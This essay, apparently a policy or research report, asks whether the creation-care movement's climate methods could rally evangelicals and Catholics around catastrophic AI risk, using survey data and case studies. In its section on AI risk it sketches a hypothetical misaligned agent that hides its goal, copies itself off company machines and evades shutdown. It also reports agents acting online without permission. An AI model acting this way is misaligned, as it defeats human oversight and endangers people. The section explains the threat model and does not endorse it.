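# Creation Care as a Model for Mobilizing Religious Concern about AI Risk

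## What creation care is and what AI risk means here

Creation care is a Christian movement, chiefly an evangelical one, that treats protecting the environment as a duty to God. It became organized in the United States in the early 1990s. In the following decade its leaders turned to climate change and tried to persuade religious conservatives to support laws cutting carbon emissions, while popes and Catholic bishops pressed the same cause separately. The campaigners' methods, which make up the creation-care playbook, were to recruit scientists who were believers, argue from harm to the poor and to unborn children, cite church teaching, and gather well-known leaders around public statements.

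Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical (a formal teaching letter from a pope) to artificial intelligence (AI) in May 2026, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026) likened it to what Pope Francis had done on climate a decade before. It is harder to say whether creation care's approach could move believers to act on the danger that advanced AI kills people in vast numbers. That depends partly on how well the approach worked for climate, where the record is mixed. Some messages and messengers changed minds, but the best-known evangelical campaign collapsed.

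### Evangelicals, Catholics and who can speak for them

Evangelicals are Protestants of many denominations who share a set of convictions. The National Association of Evangelicals' *What is an Evangelical?* uses the historian David Bebbington's summary of four marks: a "born-again" conversion that changes a person's life, obedience to the Bible as the final authority, activism in missions and social reform, and an emphasis on Christ's death on the cross as the means of redemption. None of these is political, but since the 1970s evangelicals have also been a core constituency of the Republican Party, which has shaped how their leaders respond to any new cause.

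Evangelicals are hard to count because pollsters define them differently. The association and the polling organization Lifeway Research devised a test that requires respondents to agree strongly with four statements, on the Bible, evangelism, the cross and salvation through Jesus alone. Lifeway (2015) noted that estimates ranged from 23 to 35 percent of American adults depending on the method, and Pew Research Center (2025) put evangelical Protestants at 23 percent in its 2023–24 survey. Two polls of "evangelicals" may therefore describe rather different groups of people.

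Evangelicals have no governing body. The National Association of Evangelicals includes 40 denominations from Reformed, Pentecostal, Anabaptist and other traditions, but it cannot instruct their members, and the largest evangelical denomination, the Southern Baptist Convention, runs its own policy office in Washington. In *God and Climate*, Bean and Teles explain that an evangelical leader's authority comes from building and keeping a large following and from a reputation for sound doctrine. A pastor who gets too far ahead of the congregation on a contested issue risks losing both. Mitch Hescox led the creation care movement's main organization, the Evangelical Environmental Network. He told the Pew Research Center, for *How Religion Intersects With Americans’ Views on the Environment*, that his group had gone to the top leaders first and hoped the message would trickle down, although "in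 the evangelical world, there's no real hierarchy."

Catholics, 19 percent of American adults in the same 2023–24 survey by the Pew Research Center, do have one. According to the Catechism of the Catholic Church, the church's official summary of doctrine, the pope has "supreme, full, immediate, and universal power in the care of souls." Bishops, who rank below him, have the duty of teaching the faith in their own dioceses, with the help of priests and deacons. The church asks its members for "religious assent" even to ordinary teaching that is not presented as infallible. This includes the teaching in a typical encyclical. So a pope can put a subject before every diocese in the world without collecting signatures, though Catholics may not change their minds as a result.

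### Stewardship and the growth of creation care

Both traditions base their environmental teaching on stewardship, the idea that the Earth belongs to God and human beings are caretakers who must answer for its condition. The main text is the opening of Genesis, where God gives humanity "dominion" over other creatures and sets the first man in a garden to tend it. Christians disagree about what dominion allows. Pope Benedict XVI said in a 2010 speech, quoted by the Pew Research Center, that God's command was "not a simple conferral of authority, but rather a summons to responsibility." The Cornwall Alliance, a conservative Christian group that opposes environmental regulation, reads Genesis as a call to multiply and to rule.

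The movement set out its own version of creation care in the Evangelical Environmental Network's *On the Care of Creation*. The declaration begins with the psalm "The Earth is the Lord's", repents of the damage people have done, and lists seven kinds of damage, including deforestation, species extinction, water poisoning and, sixth, "the alteration of atmosphere". Signatories commit to living frugally and to "responsible public policies". The declaration also says firmly that God is distinct from creation, which matters to evangelicals who suspect environmentalists of worshipping nature. Similarly, advocates promoted phrases such as "creation care" because they stood apart from the scientific language of secular groups.

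Four dates outline the movement's history. The first two come from a timeline by Powering a Nation, a journalism project at the University of North Carolina, and the other two come from the Pew Research Center.

- 1993: Catholic, mainline Protestant and Jewish bodies, soon joined by evangelicals, form the National Religious Partnership for the Environment to coordinate their environmental work.
- 1993–94: The Evangelical Environmental Network starts up as the Partnership's evangelical member and releases its declaration on the care of creation.
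- 2006: The Evangelical Climate Initiative publishes a call by 86 evangelical leaders for laws to reduce carbon dioxide emissions, and soon collapses under attack from other evangelicals.
- 2015: Pope Francis issues *Laudato Si'*, an encyclical on the environment and climate change.

The evangelical network began when the Partnership's founders found no evangelical counterpart to invite and asked environmentally concerned evangelicals such as Ron Sider to create one, according to *Spreading the Gospel of Climate Change* (Bean and Teles 2015), a case study for the think tank New America. Secular foundations later gave the network grants to do more on climate.

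Creation care took up climate change late and with difficulty. In 2000, the network's director, Jim Ball, named it the most important environmental issue. But according to Ball, most evangelicals had come to creation care through their own experience of nature and began with acts of personal discipleship, such as protecting an endangered species. The link between one person's conduct and climate damage was indirect and hard to explain. AI poses a similar problem, and probably a worse one, because churchgoers can drive less to help the climate but have no equally obvious way to reduce AI risk.

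### Catastrophic AI risk and everyday AI harms

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced AI will cause mass death or human extinction, either because it escapes human control or because people misuse it. Misuse is easier to picture than loss of control. For example, someone who wants to kill people could use an AI system to help make a biological weapon.

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks with many steps by itself, running programs and using websites. Suppose a company trains one that can plan weeks ahead and break into computers better than human experts can. The training rewards whatever scores well, which is not quite what the company wants, so the agent ends up pursuing a slightly different goal from the intended one. Researchers call such a system misaligned. Because correction or shutdown would interfere with its goal, the agent hides what it is doing. The company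 sees only good work and connects the agent to the internet and to thousands of other agents. The agent then copies itself onto machines the company does not own, and by the time anyone notices, nobody can switch it off. If its goal requires resources that people need to live, or requires stopping those who interfere, people die in enormous numbers.

Every step in that story is open to dispute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by experts from many countries, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. According to the report, this would require all three of the following conditions. The systems must be capable of undermining human control, they must have a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and people must deploy them in settings that give them the opportunity.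 The report also finds that experts disagree widely about how likely this is.

Some of the early steps toward a loss of control have already occurred. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, recounts that in the summer of 2026 agents inside OpenAI went online without permission and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that appeared that August, describes AI systems using limited abilities to undermine control in certain scenarios. It treats this as evidence about component capabilities, not as evidence that current systems could cause a full loss of control. It also allows that people could passively cede control without any machine seizing it.

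Everyday AI harms are those that have already happened or soon could, such as lost jobs, chatbots that injure children, deception, and surveillance. "Everyday" refers to how near they are, not how grave. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists several from the same international review, including invented information and misleading medical advice, and treats them separately from loss of control. A Computer Weekly article on AI and jobs cites an International Monetary Fund warning that the technology will probably worsen inequality. Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, sorts the dangers in much the same way in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower progress. He names loss of control, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption as separate risks. Loss of control and bioterrorism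 can end in mass death, while economic disruption belongs with the everyday harms, however painful it becomes.

The distinction matters because a church may mobilize over chatbots without ever addressing extinction. Many thoughtful Christians take AI very seriously but stop well short of claiming that it threatens human extinction. In *AI takeover*, a September 2026 article in Evangelicals Now, John Wyatt, a research scientist who belongs to the AI Christian Partnership, said that human extinction "seems overblown". But he had little doubt that AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems, especially in the hands of evil-intentioned people. Wyatt accepts most of the argument for AI risk but rejects its final step. A pollster who asked only "Are you worried about AI?" would record him as worried, and a campaigner against extinction might wrongly count him as an ally.

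Official statements need to be read with the same caution. Religion News Service's *In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve humanity* (2026) begins its account with widening inequality, weakened democracy and threats to what it means to be human. A Catholic could worry about all of these without considering loss of control over AI.

Creation care faced a similar problem. Evangelicals who would protect a local river or a rare bird did not necessarily support a national cap on carbon emissions, and Bean and Teles argue that climate legislation threatened conservative alliances in a way that local conservation fights never did. With AI, concern about a nearer problem might carry over to larger ones. A parent who begins by worrying about a harmful chatbot could come to distrust the companies and then listen to larger warnings. But that is a hypothesis about how people change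 their minds, and a law protecting children from chatbots would not confirm it.

### Four stages of mobilization

"Success" also needs to be divided into the four stages a campaign can move people through, because progress at one stage is weak evidence of progress at the next.

| Stage | On climate change | On catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | A churchgoer accepts that human activity is warming the planet | A churchgoer accepts that AI could cause mass death |
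| Concern | The churchgoer worries about it and thinks it deserves attention | The same, for AI |
| Public speech | A pastor preaches on it, or a leader signs a statement | A pastor or leader warns of it in public |
| Organized political demand | A group presses legislators for emissions cuts and persists when opponents hit back | A group presses for limits on dangerous AI and persists in the same way |

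Mobilization means moving from private concern to the last two stages. The evangelical climate campaign failed between those two stages, and Bean and Teles use two terms to describe the difference between them. Convening power is the ability to bring leaders together around a shared statement. Mobilized power is an organized base of supporters with intense policy demands who will sustain a conflict. Bean and Teles judge that the 2006 initiative had only convening power.

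The stages do not always come in order, either. Leaders may speak while their members have no view. Stephen Ellingson, who wrote a book on religious environmental groups, suspects that hardly anyone reads a denomination's official statements except staff, meeting-goers and people with an agenda, and that an ordinary Methodist or Presbyterian could not say what the church's position is. Cassandra Carmichael, who directs the National Religious Partnership for the Environment, sees more change among congregants. In the 1990s they asked the partnership's speakers why they were talking about faith and the environment together, and they no longer ask. If Carmichael is right, belief has changed modestly, though she has a stake in the answer.

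The last stage can be small in scale. Fran Pavley, who wrote California's 2002 law on emissions, told the Pew Research Center that Interfaith Power and Light, a religious environmental group, arranged for a pastor to contact a wavering legislator, who then cast one of the deciding votes. One legislator's recollection cannot prove what decided the vote, but it is the right kind of evidence because it connects a religious group to a specific demand and that demand to an outcome.

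The playbook has five parts. The first three mainly target people's beliefs and concern, and campaigners count on the last two to turn that concern into political action.

1. Messengers of shared faith, above all scientists who are also believers. A messenger is the person or body that delivers a message, as distinct from its content.
2. Moral frames, which present an issue through a value the audience already holds. Climate campaigners used harm to the poor, and later harm to the unborn and to children.
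3. Church teaching, which takes in papal encyclicals and also older beliefs about stewardship, human uniqueness, providence and the end times, some of which work against the campaigners.
4. Public statements by leaders, of which the 2006 initiative is the best-known case.
5. Coalitions that join religious bodies to one another and to secular allies.

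## What religious Americans think about climate change and about AI

### Belief and concern about climate change

White evangelicals are the most doubtful of the large religious groups in the United States that people are warming the planet. In the survey for PRRI's *The Faith Factor in Climate Change* (2023), respondents could say that human activity mostly causes climate change, that natural patterns mostly cause it, or that there is no solid evidence it is happening. Only 31 percent of white evangelicals chose human activity, while 49 percent chose natural patterns and 19 percent saw no solid evidence. The share choosing human activity was 54 percent among other white Protestants, 56 percent among white Catholics, 59 percent among Black Protestants, and 76 percent among both Hispanic Catholics and people with no religion.

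*Religion and views on the environment* (Smith, Cooperman and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly the same result from the Pew Research Center's Religious Landscape Study, a much larger survey from 2023–24, in which 28 percent of evangelicals blamed human activity. Among all U.S. adults, 61 percent blamed human activity in PRRI's survey, but only 48 percent did in Pew's. One likely reason is that Pew's respondents could answer that they were not sure, and a fifth of them did. Differences of a few points between pollsters therefore mean little. *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026) found 48 percent again in Pew's March 2026 survey of 3,524 adults.

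Concern follows a similar pattern, though it depends heavily on the wording. In April 2022 the Pew Research Center asked 10,156 adults how serious a problem climate change was. Among evangelicals, 34 percent said "extremely" or "very" serious, compared with 68 percent of people in historically Black Protestant churches and 70 percent of the unaffiliated. Far fewer people chose the stronger word "crisis" when PRRI offered it: 8 percent of white evangelicals, 19 percent of Black Protestants, 20 percent of white Catholics, 31 percent of Hispanic Catholics and 43 percent of the unaffiliated. Black Protestants were about as likely as the unaffiliated to call climate change a serious problem but much less likely to call it a crisis, so most of them apparently don't see it as an emergency.

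### How far party explains the gap

Yale and George Mason University's *Climate Change in the American Mind* surveyed 1,146 adults in November 2025 and breaks down its results by party and ideology. This is sensible because most of the religious gap on climate reflects differences in party.

In the 2022 Pew Research Center survey, only 17 percent of Republican or Republican-leaning evangelicals called climate change an extremely or very serious problem, compared with 78 percent of Democratic or Democratic-leaning evangelicals. Among people with no religion, the figures were 34 percent for Republicans and 86 percent for Democrats. On this question, evangelical Democrats were thus much closer to Democrats with no religion than to evangelical Republicans.

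Pew also estimated the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant, including age, gender, education, race and income. Republicans were 54 percentage points less likely than otherwise similar Democrats to call the problem serious. Evangelicals were 5 points less likely to do so than otherwise similar people with no religion, compared with a gap of 36 points before adjusting for party and demographics. Religious commitment (how often people pray and attend services, and how much religion matters to them) had an effect of 10 points after adjustment.

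Black Protestants and evangelicals hold much the same beliefs about the Earth. In Pew's survey, 74 percent of Black Protestants and 72 percent of evangelicals said that God gave humans both a duty to protect the Earth and a right to use it. Yet Black Protestants are twice as likely to be very concerned about the climate. The two groups also vote very differently. *Religious Groups Differ Widely in Their 2026 Midterm Preferences* (Smith 2026) found that white evangelicals and white Catholics favored Republicans, while other religious groups split or leaned Democratic. Black Protestants and white evangelicals differ in much else besides party, so this comparison only suggests that party helps explain the gap in concern.

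Religion may contribute more than the 5 points that remain for evangelical affiliation after adjusting for party. Party is a confounder, meaning a third factor that can make two other things look connected, but it may also be one of the ways religion affects climate views. If growing up in an evangelical church makes someone a Republican, and being a Republican makes that person doubt climate science, then adjusting for party hides part of the church's effect.

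A better argument from Genesis seems unlikely to close the gap, because evangelicals already accept the premise. Smith and colleagues found that 91 percent of them believe God gave humans a duty to protect the Earth. The believers who are easiest to recruit are also not the ones campaigners need most. According to the Pew Research Center, highly religious people who are very concerned about climate change make up 8 percent of American adults, and 59 percent of them are Democrats or lean Democratic. Among highly religious people who are less concerned, 83 percent are Republicans or lean Republican. A group made up of the very concerned would probably have a hard time persuading Republican legislators.

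### Whether Christians became greener

It is hard to find any effect of three decades of creation care in polls of white evangelicals.

The earliest figures come from about the time of the Evangelical Climate Initiative. Christianity Today's *What Cizik's Resignation Means for Creation Care* (2008) cites a 2006 Pew survey in which 70 percent of evangelicals said there was solid evidence of warming and 37 percent blamed human activity. By 2008, the share who saw solid evidence had fallen to 58 percent. The share who blamed human activity was 32 percent in Pew's 2022 survey and 28 percent in the Religious Landscape Study. Pew changed the format of the question over those years, so the decline may not be real, but there is no sign of a rise. The share of evangelicals who considered global warming not too serious or not a problem was almost the same in 2008 (37 percent) and 2022 (38 percent).

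PRRI asked in both 2014 and 2023 whether climate change is a "crisis," which allows a cleaner comparison. The share of white evangelicals who said it is fell from 13 percent to 8 percent, while the share of people with no religion rose from 33 percent to 43 percent, so the gap between them grew from 20 points to 35. Republicans fell from 12 percent to 6 percent and Democrats rose from 34 percent to 44 percent, widening the party gap from 22 points to 38. The two gaps grew by almost the same amount, as one would expect if churchgoers were moving with their parties. PRRI found no significant shift in the other religious groups it could track.

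Smith and colleagues report the longest series, which tracks views on environmental regulation across the whole country. The share of adults who said stricter environmental laws were worth the cost was 61 percent in 2007, 57 percent in 2014 and 60 percent in 2023–24. The share who said such laws cost too many jobs rose from 30 percent in 2007 to 38 percent in 2014 and stayed there. Pew advises caution in comparing the rounds because it switched from telephone interviews to mostly online and paper questionnaires before the last one. Among evangelicals, 44 percent said in 2023–24 that the laws were worth the cost. Branch points out in *Majorities in all religious groups acknowledge Earth is warming, new survey shows* that the study's earlier rounds appear not to have included a climate question, which makes it less useful on climate itself.

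This evidence does not rule out an effect from creation care. Evangelical opinion might have fallen further without it, and national polls would miss a change in a few hundred congregations. Cassandra Carmichael may also be right that churchgoers have grown used to the subject, since people can accept it as a religious topic and still reject the science or the policy.

Age differences among Republicans give campaigners another reason for hope. Kennedy and Pula found that 48 percent of Republicans under 30 said the federal government was doing too little about climate change, compared with 21 percent of those aged 50 and over. But the share of all Republicans who blame human activity for warming barely changed between 2016 and 2026, rising from 20 to 21 percent.

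### From concern to action on climate

Concern is the second of the four stages of mobilization, and the numbers drop quickly after it. The table shows figures on concern, voting, action and sermons for three groups. The sermon figures come from *What Political Issues Do Americans Hear About in Church?* (Alper, 2026), a Pew survey that included 1,391 people who attend services at least monthly. The rows come from different surveys, so they do not track the same individuals. The PRRI and Alper rows count only white evangelicals, while the other rows count all evangelicals.

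| Measure | Evangelicals | Black Protestants | No religion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call climate change an extremely or very serious problem | 34% | 68% | 70% | Pew Research Center, 2022 |
| Call it a crisis | 8% | 19% | 43% | PRRI, 2023 |
| Would vote only for a candidate who shares their view of it | 24% | 18% | 39% | PRRI, 2023 |
| Took at least one civic action on it in the past year | 13% | 28% | 31% | Pew Research Center, 2021 |
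| Attend monthly and recently heard clergy speak about the environment | 13% | 27% | – | Alper, 2026 |

About 34 in 100 evangelicals are very concerned about climate change, and about 13 in 100 acted on it in the past year by donating to a climate organization, contacting an elected official, volunteering or attending a rally. If all 13 were among the 34, then 38 percent of very concerned evangelicals acted. The same calculation gives 41 percent for Black Protestants and 44 percent for people with no religion. These are rough estimates, since the action survey took place a year before the concern survey and some of those who acted may not have been very concerned. Still, the three rates are surprisingly close. Very concerned evangelicals seem to act about as often as very concerned people in the other two groups, but a smaller share of evangelicals is very concerned.

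That fits the idea that doubt was the main obstacle for climate campaigners. But in all three groups, more than half of the concerned people did nothing, even though a single donation would have counted as action.

Twenty-four percent of white evangelicals would vote only for a candidate who shares their view on climate change, but only 8 percent call it a crisis. At least two-thirds of that 24 percent therefore do not consider it a crisis, and some of them presumably want a candidate who will oppose climate laws, so the figure does not measure support for climate action. A third of white evangelicals said climate was not a major issue for their vote.

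Among white evangelicals who attend regularly, Alper found that 43 percent had recently heard their clergy speak about abortion, 42 percent about homosexuality and 39 percent about Israel, but only 13 percent about the environment. Only 7 percent had heard a message purely in favor of protecting the environment, though just 1 percent had heard one purely against environmental regulations. Among Catholics, 28 percent reported some mention of the environment. In the Pew Research Center's 2022 survey, 68 percent of attenders who heard at least something about climate change in sermons were very concerned about it, against 38 percent of those who heard little or nothing. This difference doesn't establish that sermons raise concern, since, as Pew notes, people may choose churches that share their views or may remember the sermons that matter to them.

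### What believers think about AI

On AI, unlike climate, the parties are not divided over whether to worry. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited or more concerned. Pew's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* gives 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats as more concerned. By June 2026 the figure for all adults was 52 percent, up from 37 percent in 2021, according to Pew. If evangelicals answer as other Republicans do, about half of them are more concerned than excited. That is a guess from party figures, but the same method would have estimated evangelicals' views on climate fairly accurately.

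Being "more concerned than excited" about AI in daily life is a mild worry that could refer to almost anything. Polls of the general public on narrower questions mostly find fear of everyday AI harms. For example, about 7 in 10 Americans expect AI to cut jobs, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Support for slowing AI down is also widespread. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, 64 percent of adults said AI is developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In another poll that month, more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). Superintelligence ordinarily means AI that far exceeds human ability in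 nearly all intellectual work. But the US administration had begun using the word for all AI a month earlier, so some voters may have had ordinary chatbots in mind. A person can also oppose superintelligence to protect jobs, or out of dislike for the companies, without believing that it could kill everyone.

Pollsters who have surveyed Christians in particular have asked still other questions. In September 2025 Lifeway Research asked 1,200 Protestants who attend church at least monthly whether they agreed with three statements about AI. Lifeway's *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 61 percent agreed with "I am concerned about AI's influence on Christianity", half of them strongly. Churchgoers with evangelical beliefs were more likely to agree (67 percent) than those without (55 percent). Evangelicals are the more worried group here, unlike on climate.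 But the worry is about AI's effect on the faith, and a churchgoer who agreed might have been thinking of fake sermons or of children asking a chatbot about God.

Pastors' concerns are more practical still. The survey for Lifeway Research's *Pastors' Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,003 Protestant pastors what concerned them about using AI tools for ministry. The most common concerns were errors in what AI writes (84 percent), unreliable sources (81 percent) and bias in the programming (76 percent). Catastrophe was not on the list, which is reasonable for a question about ministry. A year later, Barna, a Christian polling organization, found that AI's misreading of Scripture was still a leading worry among pastors (Mbah, *Most pastors wary of AI misinterpreting Scripture, polling finds*).

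Barna's *Christians View AI as a Gift—and a Threat* comes a little closer to the question of danger, sorting people by how much opportunity and how much risk they see in AI. Nineteen percent of practicing Christians see a lot of both, compared with 10 percent of non-practicing Christians and 7 percent of people with no faith. Age could account for some of this difference, since 20 percent of Millennials and 18 percent of Gen Z see a lot of both, compared with only 2 percent of Baby Boomers. The category also combines people who fear for their jobs with any who fear extinction.

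None of these figures shows the most important number for a campaign on catastrophic AI risk, which is how many evangelicals or Catholics believe that AI could cause mass death. Neither the 61 percent worried about Christianity nor the 64 percent who think AI is moving too fast can substitute for that number.

Barna found that practicing Christians also use AI more often than most Americans and more than pastors do. According to Christianity Daily, 48 percent trust it to help them grow spiritually, and 61 percent would trust it to help improve their finances. Environmentalists had a similar difficulty appealing to people who drove to church, but AI differs from cars in that many practicing Christians trust it to help with their spiritual lives.

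### From concern to action on AI

The surveys allow only part of the same comparison for AI. In the Lifeway Research survey, 61% of Protestant churchgoers were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, and 42% would value a sermon on applying biblical principles to AI, though only 14% felt strongly about it. Lifeway did not ask them to rank AI against other issues or to say whether they had done anything about it. Alper's survey does not show how many churchgoers have heard a sermon on AI, because AI was not among its seven topics.

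The 42 percent of churchgoers interested in such a sermon may not want the kind a campaigner hopes for. Interest was highest among men (51 percent, against 34 percent of women), people aged 30 to 49 (53 percent, against 33 percent of those 65 and over) and people with college degrees. These groups were also the most comfortable with a pastor using AI to prepare sermons, and men and graduates were, if anything, less worried about AI's influence on Christianity. Individuals within each group may differ, but much of the demand seems to be for advice on using AI well, and a pastor could satisfy most of these churchgoers with a talk on honesty and screen time. Barna likewise found that one in three practicing Christians want their pastor's guidance on AI.

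### Doubt, unease and priority

It is about half right to infer from this that climate campaigners had to overcome doubt, whereas AI campaigners need only turn existing unease into a priority.

Doubt was a large obstacle on climate, since only about 3 in 10 evangelicals accept that human activity is the main cause. Another obstacle was that many evangelicals thought other problems mattered more. In 2022 the Pew Research Center asked people who considered climate change not too serious, or no problem at all, why they thought so, and allowed more than one reason. This group included 38 percent of evangelicals. Thirty-four percent of all evangelicals, or nearly nine in ten of those who were unconcerned, said there are much bigger problems in the world, while only 15 percent of all evangelicals said climate change is not happening. Some who cited bigger problems were surely giving a polite excuse.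 But a campaigner who had won the scientific argument would still have had to explain why climate mattered as much as abortion.

Religious Americans are uneasy about AI, and their unease crosses party lines in a way that concern about climate change does not. But most of it is about things other than catastrophe. Chow (2025) found in *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom* that Christian leaders also spoke mainly about families, relationships, work and the church. Someone who wants believers to act on catastrophic AI risk therefore has to persuade them that the catastrophe is possible before asking them to rank it highly. They may well doubt it, as John Wyatt did, and there is no reason to think he is unusual.

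The lack of a party divide may not last, either. The same Pew Research Center analysis that found Republicans and Democrats equally worried about AI also found that they differ widely in how far they trust the United States to regulate it. Concern about regulation has hurt the climate cause among evangelicals. In 2022, 56 percent of them thought it extremely or very likely that the country would overreact to climate change with many unnecessary environmental rules. According to Chow, Christians who want limits on AI also disagree with President Trump and his allies in the technology industry, who favor light regulation. If AI safety comes to look like a Democratic cause, the climate polls suggest that white evangelicals will mostly follow their party. Party loyalty could instead help AI safety if conservative Christians make it their own cause first.

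## Scientists and other experts who share the audience's faith

Creation care campaigners looked for scientists who were also believers. They hoped that churchgoers who dismissed the evidence when it came from environmentalists or Democrats would listen to a fellow believer.

### How shared faith might persuade

Churchgoers cannot check global temperature records themselves, so whether they accept climate change depends mostly on whom they trust. When a scientist shares their faith, they have less reason to suspect that the science is a pretext for a political program.

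Shared faith may also remove a perceived conflict between religion and climate science. In *We're Doing God's Science* (Folger 2008), Richard Cizik, then the National Association of Evangelicals' vice president for governmental affairs, said that evangelicals see scientists as Darwinians, and that because most evangelicals reject evolution, they also reject what scientists tell them about the climate. A plainly devout climate scientist shows them that they can accept the science and keep their faith.

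But this conflict may matter less than Cizik thought. The National Survey of Religious Leaders covered 1,600 clergy in 2019 and 2020. According to Religion News Service's *Are evangelical clergy outliers on science?*, 87 percent of evangelical clergy would encourage a depressed congregant to see a mental health professional, and 64 percent of white evangelical clergy accept withholding treatment from dying patients in some circumstances. White evangelical clergy trust medical science but mostly reject climate science. Mark Chaves, the Duke University sociologist who led the survey, suspects that partisan politics explains this difference more than theology does. If Chaves is right, a devout scientist can reassure evangelicals that the science doesn't threaten their faith without addressing their main objection, which is political.

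Finally, a respected believer who speaks up can make it easier for others to do the same. People who are privately worried may keep quiet because they assume nobody else at church agrees. Research summarized in *Muslim religious leaders’ views of climate change* suggests that a group's shared beliefs influence what its members think about the climate. A speaker who changes what seems normal in a congregation could therefore lead worried members to speak publicly, which better evidence alone may not do.

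### Houghton, Hayhoe and Moerman

Cizik is the clearest case of one believer persuading another. Sir John Houghton, a Welsh physicist and devout evangelical, had run Britain's national weather service. From 1988 to 2002 he helped lead the scientific working group of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. He and Calvin DeWitt, an American professor who directed a Christian environmental institute, organized a three-day conference at Oxford for evangelicals and climate scientists. Cizik dates it to 2002, though Houghton later gave the year as 2001.

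In Big Think's *What changed your mind about climate change?*, Cizik recalls arriving at the conference believing that scientists disagreed about climate change and that he had no stake in the argument. He says the evidence "virtually knocked me off my feet." Houghton then told him that if he was persuaded of the science, he could not be quiet. Cizik knew he would face consequences for speaking out, and even his closest friends opposed it. He still signed the conference's declaration, which called for cutting global carbon dioxide emissions to below 1990 levels well before 2050. In an account in the GFM Archives, Jim Ball described him as the association's first senior official to deal seriously and publicly with global warming. Houghton traced the Evangelical Climate Initiative of 2006 to this meeting. Cizik resigned from the association in 2008.

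Shared faith seems to have mattered most at the last step, when a fellow Christian made Cizik feel that silence was wrong. A religiously mixed group of experts had already convinced him of the science at a meeting that Christians organized. Houghton told Henderson (2006), in *Reason and light*, that he had brought leading IPCC scientists to Oxford and that by no means all of them were Christians. He told Folger that Cizik was impressed by their humility and their reluctance to claim more than they were sure of. This account depends on the memories of two men who were both committed to the cause, and it concerns a professional lobbyist, who may have been easier to reach than an ordinary churchgoer. But Houghton reached other leaders too. Christianity Today (2021) credits him with helping to convince John Stott, a prominent English preacher, and Rick Warren, the pastor of a California megachurch.

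Katharine Hayhoe, an atmospheric scientist at Texas Tech University, is better known to the public than Houghton was. She is an evangelical and has served as climate ambassador for the World Evangelical Alliance, according to Christian Daily's *Among all crises the climate is our biggest existential threat*. Her faith has not spared her hostility from other evangelicals, as the title of Ciliberto's *Despite Hate From Evangelicals, Katharine Hayhoe Sees Climate Hope* (2021) shows. According to Christian Daily, the wider resistance arises because many American evangelicals associate government action on climate with liberal efforts to control the economy.

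Unlike Hayhoe, who is a professor at a state university, Jessica Moerman holds positions inside evangelical institutions. She has a doctorate in earth and atmospheric sciences, is a pastor, runs the Evangelical Environmental Network, and sits on the board of the National Association of Evangelicals. According to Sojourners' *What It's Like to Be an Evangelical Climate Scientist*, she begins her climate talks with scripture. Experiments with Hayhoe's lectures give some reason to doubt that opening with scripture makes much difference.

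### Experiments with Hayhoe's lectures

Webb and Hayhoe (2017), in *Assessing the Influence of an Educational Presentation on Climate Change Beliefs*, tested one of Katharine Hayhoe's lectures on undergraduates at Houghton College, an evangelical college in New York State. The second author, Doug Hayhoe, is Katharine's father. The 88 students answered questions about global warming before and after the lecture. Some heard it live, some watched a recording, and the rest watched the recording without the material that answers common misconceptions.

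All three groups moved toward accepting climate science, with no significant difference between them. The blogger dana1981 (2017) reports in *Study* that after the lecture, 48 percent of students were more inclined to accept that warming is happening, 39 percent were more inclined to blame human activity, 52 percent were more worried, and 55 percent gave the issue a higher priority. Most of the others did not change their answers. These percentages do not measure how far anyone moved. About half the students were conservatives and Republicans, and 63 percent called themselves evangelicals.

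Doug Hayhoe and colleagues (2019), in *Changing Evangelical Minds on Climate Change*, showed a recorded lecture to students at Houghton College, Dallas Baptist University, and Tyndale University College in Toronto. Some students saw a long version with a Christian framework, and others saw a shorter one with only the science. Views changed most at Dallas Baptist, which had the most conservative students. The share of students there who thought global warming was happening rose from 51 to 87 percent, according to Physics World's *Evangelical source changes evangelical minds on climate* (2019). When the Dallas students retook the survey a month later, their answers to most questions still differed significantly from their original ones.

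Students who saw the version of the lecture without the Christian framework changed their views just as much, except on one question about Christian responsibility. Doug Hayhoe concluded that the endorsement of a trusted host, here the students' own college, may matter more than religious content. He suggested to Physics World that an equally gifted speaker who was not known as an evangelical might do as well with an evangelical host. That is plausible and fits what happened to Cizik at Oxford, but the experiment did not test it, because every student heard the same speaker at an evangelical college. Perhaps a good lecture persuades undergraduates whoever hosts or gives it. To test these explanations, researchers would have to vary the host and what the students know about the speaker's faith.

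E. Calvin Beisner, the founder of the Cornwall Alliance, raised two other objections in the Christian Post article *What if evangelical students heard more than one side*. One is that students who hear only one side of an argument will naturally move toward it. The other is that the 2019 article did not mention that its lead author was the lecturer's father. The family connection is a good reason to want an independent team to repeat the work, though it does not make the results wrong. The first objection is more serious for campaigners, since evangelicals outside the classroom do hear the other side, often from the Cornwall Alliance.

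Both studies also compared students' answers with their own earlier ones, rather than with those of similar students who heard no lecture. Some students may have given the answers they thought their college wanted. Neither study measured behavior, so nobody knows whether any students later contacted a legislator or raised the subject at church. The studies are decent evidence that a lecture by an expert can change young evangelicals' beliefs and concern for at least a month, but they don't show that it mobilizes them.

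### Clergy who accept climate change but stay silent

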